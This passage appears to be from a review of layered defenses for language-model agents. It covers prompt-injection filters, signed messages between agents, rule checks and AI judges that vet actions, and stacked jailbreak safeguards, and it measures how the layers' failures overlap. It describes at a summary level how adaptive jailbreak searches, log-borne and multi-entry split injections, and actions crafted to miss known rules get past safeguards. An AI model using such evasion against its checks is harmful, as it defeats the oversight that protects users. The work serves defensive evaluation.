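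But the table does not show that all three layers are needed. Three layers in a fixed order have eight subsets, and this series covers only four. It omits guardrails alone, verification alone and the two pairs that include verification. If verification alone had an ASR of 8.7%, the other two layers would add nothing. The stack would match the multiplicative benchmark if guardrails alone had an ASR of about 42% and verification alone about 27%. If either ASR were lower and the other no higher, the layers would overlap.

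The same gap affects another of the paper's conclusions, that no single mechanism gives acceptable protection. The paper reports an overall attack success rate for only one mechanism on its own, the content filter.

One detail in Ramakrishnan and Balaji's text suggests some overlap between guardrails and the content filter. They credit guardrails with cutting context manipulation and instruction override attacks by 62% to 67%, but guardrails placed behind the content filter cut those attacks by only 50% and 43%, respectively. They do not specify which configuration the higher figures come from. If those figures are for guardrails alone, about a quarter of instruction override attacks would have succeeded against guardrails, compared with 25.1% against guardrails and filter together, so the filter would have added almost nothing against that kind of attack.

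False positives fell as layers were added. This is unusual because a layer that can only block should never reduce them. The explanation offered is that response verification can recover from overly aggressive filtering. If so, a later layer overrules an earlier one, and it might also release some attacks that the filter had correctly flagged. Separate counts of what each layer flagged and what verification released would show whether this happens.

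The 94.3% for task performance comes from question-answering tests, including the general multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag, so it does not measure benign utility for an agent that has to call tools.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji's paper also shows signs of careless preparation, so its results deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The acknowledgments contain an unfilled placeholder for the funder's name, and the reference list includes the improbable page ranges 1234–1245 and 12345–12356.

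### Pipelines that read security logs

Security teams use language models to summarize logs, the records that servers keep of logins, requests and errors. Outsiders can add text to some of those records just by contacting a server, so a log can contain a prompt injection.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Without the added defenses, 83.4% of attacks succeeded on average and 88.2% in the worst case. A pipeline of input filtering, prompt hardening and output validation reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving 8.4%. (Measured from the average, 8.4% would be a cut of 89.9%, so the larger figure seems to start from the worst case.)

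These figures compare no defense with the complete pipeline. They could come from three layers that each stop about half of the attacks that reach them, or equally from one strong layer and two useless ones. Results for each layer alone and for each pair would distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues cite the study as an example of a layered pipeline, and contrast such fixed sets of controls with their own matched comparisons of subsets.

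Another result in the study suggests that the layers contribute unequally. Attacks that spread an injection over several log entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. The model receives the whole injection, but a filter that checks entries one by one does not, so the pipeline may depend almost entirely on its other two layers against these attacks.

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a smaller study, describes a two-layer defense for security alerts, with Gemma 3 12B as the model. The first layer uses rules designed to catch odd structure and known attack phrases. It stopped 3 of 20 injections and left the other 17 to later defenses. A total for the whole pipeline would not have shown how few the first layer caught.

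*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) adds two defenses separately to the same base configuration, which wraps log fields in tags and warns the model that they are untrusted. One variant adds a keyword scrubber, and the other limits the output to fixed choices, such as benign, suspicious or malicious. Comparing each variant with the base shows what its added defense contributes. No configuration includes both, so the design cannot show whether the scrubber and the output limit would compose.

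Limiting the output to fixed choices avoids the main weakness of exact matching, because the model has no free text in which to disguise a secret. But an attacker could still get the model to mark an intrusion as benign, since that is one of the permitted answers.

### Four controls between six agents

Paul and Nandy's *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) comes closer to a full comparison because it tests four controls both individually and all together. The system tested had six agents that analyzed financial documents. One of them, an orchestrator, divided the work among the others and combined their results.

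The first control, message signing, attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents. Sanitization checks the structure, length and content of everything that enters or leaves an agent. Privilege scoping gives each agent only the tools its role needs. Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in who sends what to whom.

Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 routes into the system and grouped the routes into four categories. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. The benchmark row below is calculated from their results.

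| Controls | Direct, from the user | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitization | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Privilege scoping | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four, expected from the benchmark | 6.2% | 6.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
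| All four, observed | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

By the usual definitions, the controls compose in the first three categories and overlap in the fourth. These labels are uncertain because the observed and expected rates differ by only two to four attacks in each category. It is much clearer that the controls stop different kinds of attacks. Signing stopped most attacks between agents but none from users or tool results, while sanitization did almost the reverse. Chu's argument for placing controls at different levels had lacked this kind of evidence.

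The division of labor also affects how to calculate the benchmark. Multiplying the controls' average rates over all 14 routes predicts that 7.1% of attacks will succeed against the full stack. Calculating the benchmark within each category and then averaging gives 4.1%. The second figure is the fairer standard because controls that specialize in different attacks can easily beat the first without helping each other.

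Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the categories by their number of routes reproduces the 31.2%, but gives 3.2% for the full stack rather than the reported 4.2%. Some of the other rates are also impossible with the sample they describe. Four routes with 50 attacks each make 200 attempts, so the rate must be a multiple of 0.5%, which rules out both 4.6% and 1.2%.

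The starting point already included rules in the agents' system prompts, although Paul and Nandy's slides for an ICML 2026 workshop label it "no defenses". The four controls therefore ran on top of a fifth layer, and nobody measured what that layer contributed on its own.

The good result for message signing is surprising because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already followed an injection can sign its own harmful output. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar problem when one CaMeL agent trusted a request from another. The record of origin might help, but Paul and Nandy do not explain how the receiving agent would use it to recognize harmful content from a legitimate sender.

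Paul and Nandy did not test pairs of controls or the full stack with one control removed, so it is unclear whether the system needs all four. Privilege scoping, for example, did the least by itself and might be unnecessary for these attacks once the other three are running. They also used the same attacks on every configuration, having revised them to get past the system-prompt rules but not to get past the four controls.

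The paper reports that the controls add 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, but not how many legitimate workflows the full stack completes. The sanitizer's classifier has a false positive rate of 2.3%, and a typical workflow contains 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of legitimate workflows would trigger at least one false alarm.

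## Rule checks and AI judges on the same agent actions

Paul and Nandy measured how often each control failed, but not whether two controls failed on the same attacks. According to the research agenda *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether an agent's layers fail independently enough for defense in depth to work. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, recorded every layer's verdict on every case, so shared failures can be counted.

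The study covers action checks, which inspect a proposed tool call before it runs. One layer is a set of 174 text rules from a tool that Yang (2026) described in *AgentTrust*. Each rule checks the action for a pattern. The other four are language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer judged the same 1,119 actions, including shell commands, database queries and package installations. It could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. The miss rates below are for the 560 actions whose correct verdict was "block".

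Yang assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and tests whether the checks would stop the agent's next actions. Nobody adapted those actions to get past the checks. The judges also received only the action, whereas TaskShield compares it with the user's request. In the office example, they would have to classify sending bank statements to an outside address as dangerous or safe without the manager's request, which was only for a summary and a forwarded invoice.

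### Two pairs with different results

Every harmful action goes through unless a layer stops it, so the multiplicative benchmark is the product of the two miss rates. In this table, sending an action to a person counts as stopping it.

| Pair | Miss rate of each layer | Expected joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku, Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

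The rules and Opus compose, while Haiku and Opus overlap. Opus alone missed 59 harmful actions. The rules stopped 52 of those and Haiku stopped 30, even though Haiku does better than the rules when each works alone. From these counts, the correlation between misses (phi) is about −0.02 for the rules and Opus and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus. Adding Haiku still halves the number of harmful actions that get past Opus, but the cut would be almost 90% if Haiku's misses were independent of Opus's.

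In a second *AgentTrust* report (2026), Yang gives a reason to expect rules and judges to miss different things. Some dangerous actions contain a recognizable string, such as a command that wipes a whole disk, and a rule can find it with little computation. Others look just like legitimate work. An agent may read a stored password to repair a broken service or to steal the password, and a rule that blocks the theft also blocks the repair. A judge can take into account where the data is going and how much of it the agent is taking.

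Yang's most extreme example is two identical commands that differ only in purpose. No rule can tell them apart, and neither can a judge given only the command. The judge would also need the user's request or the session history.

### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang expresses the overlap as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would let through as many harmful actions as the real stack:

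n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Two independent layers always give n = 2. For example, if each misses 10%, together they miss 1%, so n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.1) = 2.

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.54% of harmful actions, so g is 0.1054. Their joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.0518:

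n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) = 1.32

The pair is therefore worth about a layer and a third. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the rules with Opus.

The measure has a floor, which is the value it takes if every action that the better layer misses also gets past the other one. The joint miss rate then equals the better layer's own rate:

floor = ln(lowest single miss rate) / ln(g)

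The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, and it rises as the gap between those rates grows. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Pairing it with a single judge gave scores between 1.91 and 1.97, close to the score for independent layers. The floors for those pairs are between 1.83 and 1.88, so they would have scored nearly as high even if the blocklist had caught nothing that the judge missed.

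The next table uses Yang's strict definition, under which a layer misses any harmful action it doesn't block. Sending the action to a person no longer counts as a catch.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Harmful actions missed by the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 53 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
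| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |

Adding the rules, which are a set of text patterns, to any one of the four judges caught more harmful actions than adding the other three judges did.

Using judges from different companies did not help much either. Yang ran a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with another judge was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while pairing it with the rules was equivalent to 1.83. This agrees with earlier research, cited in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, that found models from different providers make correlated errors.

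The pattern held when the Claude models changed. In the main experiment, Anthropic's service answered 50 of the 112 batches of Opus requests with an older version than Yang had requested. Yang noticed only because the software recorded which model answered each call. In a rerun with fixed versions, some miss rates were very different. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions, while the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Yet two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

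These results call for caution because the actions come from three sets, none large enough to establish the difference between the two kinds of pair by itself. All three sets also come from the project that produced the rules. Yang therefore ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team. Every layer missed most of them. The pairs with rules fell a little under halfway between the floor and full independence, and the pairs of judges fell less than a fifth of the way. The order was the same as before, but the rules looked much less independent than on Yang's own data.

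### Independent layers can still be weak

The rules missed 13.4% of harmful actions overall, but the rate varied widely across the three sets. They missed about 6% in each of the first two sets. Yang had tuned the rules on the first and patched them after testing on the second. They missed 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third set, which covers cloud accounts, software supply chains and other areas that the rules were not written for.

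A layer that misses half of all harmful actions can only halve the number that get past another layer, even if the two are independent. Haiku also halved the number that got past Opus, although the two were strongly correlated. A competent layer that catches many of the same actions as another can therefore add as much protection as a weak, independent one.

This changed how the stacks compared. On the second set, under the strict definition, the stack of rules and a judge significantly outperformed the stack of two judges in all 12 comparisons. On the unfamiliar set, the stack with rules did better in only one of the 12.

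More accurate rules did not necessarily help the stack. Yang wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud systems and tested it on the unfamiliar set. In the second *AgentTrust* report, the pack raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 56% but made no difference in the three categories where legitimate and harmful actions look alike. In the later study, it lowered the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the strict definition.

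To find out what the pack adds to a stack, Yang started with three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but a new layer caught. The last column adds up these counts for all four ways of choosing three judges from four, so it can count the same action more than once.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
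| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 9 |

The pack added nothing, because every judge had already caught all 15 harmful actions that it newly blocked on the unfamiliar set. A fourth judge had about the same miss rate as the original rules but contributed only a quarter as much, so a layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in the stack.

The number of equivalent layers can also mislead. On the unfamiliar set, the pack lowered it from 2.05 to 1.88 for the rules with Opus, even though the pair missed as many harmful actions as before. The number fell because the rules had improved on harmful actions that Opus already caught, which made the pair appear less independent. A developer who relied on this measure alone might reject a harmless improvement.

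Yang warns against concluding from this one pack that extra rules are always redundant. The pack could be useful in other ways, for example by blocking some actions without calling a judge.

### When sending an action to a person counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. The other layers each sent between 2 and 17. Yang reports that five conclusions changed depending on how the study counted these verdicts.

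| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra catches when GPT-5.5 joins the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

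GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge and the least correlated with the others on the generous count, but its accuracy and correlations are ordinary on the strict count. Yang calls all five changes reversals, although the last three are closer to changes of degree. All five come from the same small group of verdicts.

Counting review as a catch also affects the comparison between rules and extra judges. All four judges together then miss five harmful actions, fewer than the rules combined with any one Claude judge. A company with careful reviewers could reasonably prefer the four judges, though it would have to pay people to check the actions the judges send for review.

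Neither count is right for every product, and the study included no human reviewers. The generous count fits if a person examines each action and usually decides correctly. CaMeL's designers doubted that people would keep doing so when they face too many requests. If the software discards any action that nobody reviews, a review verdict works as a block and should also count as a false alarm whenever the action was legitimate.

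### False alarms add up

A harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a legitimate action fails if any layer blocks it. If two layers wrongly block shares f1 and f2 of legitimate actions, and their errors are independent, together they block

1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)

If a rule check and an AI judge each wrongly block 5% of legitimate actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. If they wrongly block exactly the same actions, the total stays at 5%. Correlation between the layers' errors therefore makes the second layer less useful against attacks but also less disruptive to ordinary work.

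In one configuration of the first version of Yang's tool, an AI judge reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked, and the tool applied the more severe of the two verdicts. According to the second *AgentTrust* report, this reduced misses but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%, and overall accuracy fell to 88.0%. The increase in false alarms can be far larger when more defenses are combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven jailbreak safeguards running together refused 83% of harmless prompts, while the strictest one alone refused 39%.

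Yang's second version consults the judge only when the rules don't settle the case, and acts on the judge's answer only when its confidence is high. On the set of 630 actions, misses fell from 6.1% with rules alone to 0.9%, while false alarms stayed at 2.1%. Layered defenses can evidently avoid some of the extra false alarms by limiting when each layer may intervene. But Yang had already patched the rules using those same actions, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

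### Why separate checks fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. To make critical programs more reliable, they proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version ran on the same million random tests, and all of them were right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more versions should have failed together in about 126 tests if their failures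 were independent, but this happened in 1,255 tests.

Some students had independently made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also noted that their result came from a single program and did not mean that multiple versions were useless.

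*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting helped much less when most of a group shared the same mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

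*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that differences in how programs are written do not establish that they fail independently. Two programs can use different code and still fail on the same inputs. Likewise, defenses that work in different ways may still miss the same attacks.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain how difficulty alone can cause joint failures, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular case. Suppose that two versions fail independently on each individual case. Over all cases, the probability that both fail is still

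mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

The first term is the usual prediction for independent layers. The second is positive whenever some cases are harder than others.

When applied to judges, the model can produce figures very close to Yang's. In an invented example, 10% of harmful actions are hard, and each judge misses 70% of those and 4% of the rest, or 10.6% overall. The judges don't influence each other or share any special weakness, yet 5.0% of harmful actions get past both. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict 1.1%.

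Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, A and B, which may find different cases hard. The probability that both fail becomes

mean(θA) × mean(θB) + covariance(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same cases, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence would predict. Text rules and judges are good candidates for a low covariance, because an action with no telltale string is hard for a rule to catch but may be easy for a judge.

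Choosing very different methods can still be a mistake. Littlewood and colleagues note that if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair built with A and B can fail more often than two programs built with A. The rules were similarly weak on Yang's unfamiliar actions.

### What the study could not establish

Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' shared failure comes from some actions being harder to catch. For each pair of judges, an action's difficulty score was the share of the remaining layers that missed it. Comparing actions of similar difficulty removed 61.8% of the excess in joint misses when the score used only the other two judges and review counted as a miss, and 31.8% when the score also included the rules and review counted as a catch.

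No figure in that range is better supported by the data than the others. Adding the rules lowers the estimate because their misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. But a score based on two judges has only three possible values, so it is a crude measure of difficulty. Difficulty may also account for some of the joint misses that the score leaves unexplained, so those misses are not evidence that the judges share some other weakness.

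Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, might fool several judges at once. They got past both judges in a pair less often than other commands of similar difficulty, but at most three did so in any pair, too few to rule out the explanation entirely.

The study also did not prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang found no significant correlation between them, but a test on so few joint misses could easily overlook a moderate one. In Yang's main test, a pair needed an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 to count as independent. An odds ratio of 1 means that a miss by one layer does not change the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed after Yang corrected for testing several pairs. When review counted as a catch, the plausible range of the odds ratio for the rules and GPT-5.5 was 0.31 to 10.02. All four pairs passed a looser test,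 but so did a pair of clearly correlated judges, so Yang rejected that test as evidence of independence.

An attacker who knows the rules could also write a harmful action that matches none of them. The judge would then be the only working layer, no matter how independent the two had looked on a fixed set of actions. Yang did not study such attacks, but Alotaibi and Ahmed measured correlation while an attacker was adapting to the safeguards.

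## Seven stacked jailbreak safeguards and three ways to measure overlap

Jailbreaks come from the user, not from third-party content such as an email, and they involve no tools to misuse, so studying them reveals little about privilege separation or action checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is still relevant because its attacks adapted to each safeguard and to whole stacks. Researchers have rarely tested prompt injection defenses this way.

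The main target was Vicuna-7B, a weakly aligned model from 2023 that is far smaller than the models behind current agents. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because researchers can only measure whether safeguards fail together if the safeguards sometimes fail. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, also used some old models after the newest commercial ones resisted nearly every attack in pilot runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claims about frontier models or prompt injection, and their exact figures probably don't transfer to either. The measurement problems they found could affect any study that tests layers separately.

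### The stack and the two attacks

The attacker had 100 goals, each a harmful request from a public benchmark. The main attack was an automated search that improved its prompts over many rounds. It ran separately against each safeguard, using knowledge of how that safeguard worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated everything three times with different random seeds. In the second attack, a language model rewrote its own prompts based on the target's replies. It tried a median of 24 prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the search.

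| Safeguard | What it does | ASR, search | ASR, attacking model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the target model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks odd strings, using simple statistics | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the target's internal activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
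| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier layer of the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Against the search, the guard model cut the ASR from 74% to 3%. The perturbation aggregator cut it only to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

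### Goals, prompts and whole stacks

"Two safeguards fail together" can mean three different things. Suppose an attacker wants a phishing email and faces a filter and a guard model.

- Overlap in goals: the attacker gets the email past the filter with one prompt and past the guard with another. Both safeguards fail on this goal, although each might have blocked the prompt that beat the other.
- Overlap in prompts: both safeguards receive the same prompt, and both let it through.
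- Success against the assembled stack: the attacker works against both safeguards at once and finds a single prompt that gets past them and still produces the email.

None of these results determines the others. Suppose separate attacks on the filter and the guard each reach all 100 goals, so the overlap in goals is complete. Even so, there may be no prompt in the test that beats both. The attacker might then write new prompts that beat both and reach all 100 goals, or no such prompts might exist. In a real stack, an early layer can also change the text that a later one receives.

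The identity that links two layers' joint miss rate to phi, the correlation between their misses, assumes that both layers receive the same input, so it applies only to overlap in prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their study confused overlap in prompts with overlap in goals.

### The same attack run twice

For overlap in goals, the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had a phi between 0.488 and 0.646. Much of this correlation may come from the attack itself rather than from weaknesses the safeguards share. When Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the three runs of the search against the undefended model, the average phi was 0.620.

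Two runs against the same system can differ only because of chance in the search or inconsistent grading, so two safeguards that did nothing would get a phi of roughly 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs scored higher, but none clearly exceeds the control, because the largest difference is 0.026 and the three control values (0.564, 0.637 and 0.658) vary by up to 0.094. One of the researchers also labeled a sample of responses by hand, and no pair exceeded the control when these labels replaced the automated ones.

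This result means that the experiment cannot attribute the safeguards' shared failures to any particular combination of mechanisms. The failures are still correlated, since phi would be near zero if they were independent.

The attacker beat the guard model so rarely that phi could not be high for any of the six pairs that included it. Their low values, 0.014 to 0.110, therefore do not show that the layers are diverse. For layers with attack success rates of 3% and 72%, phi cannot exceed about 0.11. The guard and the likelihood filter reached 0.110, so the few goals that got past the guard almost always got past the filter too.

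### Easy goals and hard goals

Some goals are easy to achieve no matter which safeguard is in place, and that alone makes safeguards fail together. Researchers found the same difficulty effect in separately written software. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect's size in two ways.

For one estimate, they measured each goal's difficulty by its success rate against the undefended model, then calculated how strongly the safeguards' failures were still correlated after controlling for difficulty. The average phi for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association.

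The other estimate comes from a statistical model of each attempt:

log-odds of success = a_d + u_i

Here a_d depends only on the safeguard d, and u_i depends only on the goal i. In this model, the safeguards share only the difficulty of the goals. The model predicts an average phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed 0.585.

The 71% estimate relies on only three undefended runs per goal. This is a coarse measure of difficulty, which may be why it leaves more of the association unexplained. The share also depends on the experiment. By the same method, difficulty accounted for 48% of the association under the second attack and 34% when the search targeted Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023 with stronger safety training. (Yang's estimates for action checks varied widely too.)

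### Every safeguard on the same prompts

To measure overlap in prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the 800 final prompts from one full set of searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so they failed together every time. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

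Phi could not distinguish safeguards with the same blind spot from safeguards that do nothing on these prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the undefended model on the same prompts. If a safeguard's failures match the undefended model's almost exactly, it adds almost no protection.

This comparison also identifies safeguards that block many prompts but add little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with the undefended model's. Almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its results correlated at 0.520 with the undefended model's, so it stopped many prompts that would have worked.

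On the shared prompts, the perturbation aggregator was also less effective when the attack had been adapted to it. It cut the ASR from 76% to 54% on prompts that the search had developed against undefended Vicuna, but only from 74% to 60% on prompts developed against the aggregator itself.

### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has tested each layer separately might estimate the stack's ASR by counting the goals that the attacker reached in every test. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this composed estimate with direct attacks on six stacks: all seven safeguards, the same stack without the guard model, and four pairs. The last column is the multiplicative benchmark, calculated from the published rates.

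| Stack | Composed estimate | Measured ASR | Best single layer | Multiplicative benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% | 64% |
| Likelihood filter, token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe, refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% | 74% |
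| Token-anomaly filter, perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% | 65% |

The measured rate was higher than the composed estimate every time, though the difference for the full stack is too small to be meaningful. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that composed estimates make stacks look safer than they are, and attribute this to interactions between the layers.

Chance in the search could produce much of the same gap without any interaction. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of goals, with a phi of 0.620. The share of goals on which both succeed is

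0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Counting only the goals reached in both runs would therefore make a model with no safeguards look seven points safer. The gaps for the four pairs are seven to nine points. The estimate for the six-layer stack requires success in six separate searches, which would lower the figure further.

The multiplicative benchmark avoids this problem because it uses each layer's overall rate instead of matching individual goals. All four pairs came within about two points of the benchmark. They did no better than their stronger layer alone, because at least one layer in each pair had almost no effect on its own. The six-layer stack beat the benchmark by about seven points, so it composes, although sampling error could explain much of that difference.

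Seven of 300 attacks succeeded against all seven safeguards combined, compared with nine against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six layers added any protection.

An earlier version of the study found the opposite error. The composed estimate for the six layers without the guard was 19%, but no attack on the assembled stack succeeded, because the search never found a prompt that passed every input check. That version used different thresholds and had a flaw in its random seeding. The zero success rate may have reflected the limits of the search as much as the strength of the stack.

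### Refusals that no single layer causes

The composed estimate was also too low for false refusals. At least one safeguard, tested alone, refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts, which gives an estimate of 60%. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had answered with each safeguard alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the estimate was 90%, and the stack refused 99.5%.

The extra refusals of harmless prompts are stronger evidence of interference than the attack results, because the harmless prompts were fixed and involved no search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these refusals to the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator. Both change how the model generates its answer, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone.

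They also calculate that the stack would refuse 81% of these prompts if the layers' refusals were independent, which is close to the measured 83%. But the undefended model already refuses 8% of the prompts, and the calculation counts those refusals once for every layer. Counting them only once, as the proportional benchmark does, gives an expected rate of about 68%, which is 15 points below the measured rate.

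The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards stopped two more attacks in 300 but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 83%. Without the guard model, the other six refused 82% of harmless prompts, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

### How a different attack changed the best layer

When the attacking model replaced the search, the attack success rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, even though the attacking model tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard classified the search's prompts as jailbreaks but many of the attacking model's prompts as harmless.

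The guard reduced the second attack's successes only from 67 to 58 out of 300 attempts. With the guard, 81% of attempts failed, compared with 78% with no safeguard at all. The comparison is rough because the attacking model worked on each configuration separately, but the guard clearly helped much less than it had against the search.

The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, had no measurable effect on the search but cut the second attack's ASR from 22% to 7%, the lowest of any safeguard. A developer who tested with only one attack would choose either the guard or the priming prompt, depending on the attack.

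A real attacker can try both attacks. Based on the published counts, at least one succeeded 76% of the time against the undefended model, 76% with the priming prompt and 21% with the guard. The guard is still the most valuable safeguard in this stack, but it is much weaker than it appeared from the 3% figure.

Simpler attacks changed the ranking again. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts when the same fixed string was attached to every request, but none of the prompts from the adaptive search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 undisguised harmful requests, but none of the search's prompts on Vicuna.

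By contrast, the conclusion about pairs also held under the second attack. Repeated runs of that attack on the undefended model had an average phi of 0.296. Only one of the 15 pairs that excluded the guard exceeded that average, by 0.030, which is well within the variation between control runs.

### Fixed attacks and newer models

Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defenses. They chose jailbreaks that had succeeded on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defenses. Most combinations of detectors did better than the best single detector in the combination. The expected figures below come from the multiplicative benchmark.

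| Pair of input detectors | Average cut in ASR from each | Expected cut | Observed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, WildGuard | 54.0%, 79.9% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Likelihood filter, Prompt Guard | 19.2%, 54.0% | 62.8% | 69.6% |

Prompt Guard and WildGuard, two models trained to classify prompts, overlap. The likelihood filter is weak alone but composes with Prompt Guard. The expected figures are approximate because they multiply averages over five types of attack, which favors detectors that specialize in different types. The filter's contribution might also disappear against an adaptive attacker, since the similar filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack had almost no effect once the search could work around it.

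Alotaibi and Ahmed's method works poorly on models that resist most attacks. On Llama-2, the search reached only about 15% of goals without safeguards, and the three control values ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. That range is too wide to serve as a baseline for any pair. No attack got past the seven-layer stack, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Researchers would probably have even fewer failures to compare on a modern model with strong safeguards.

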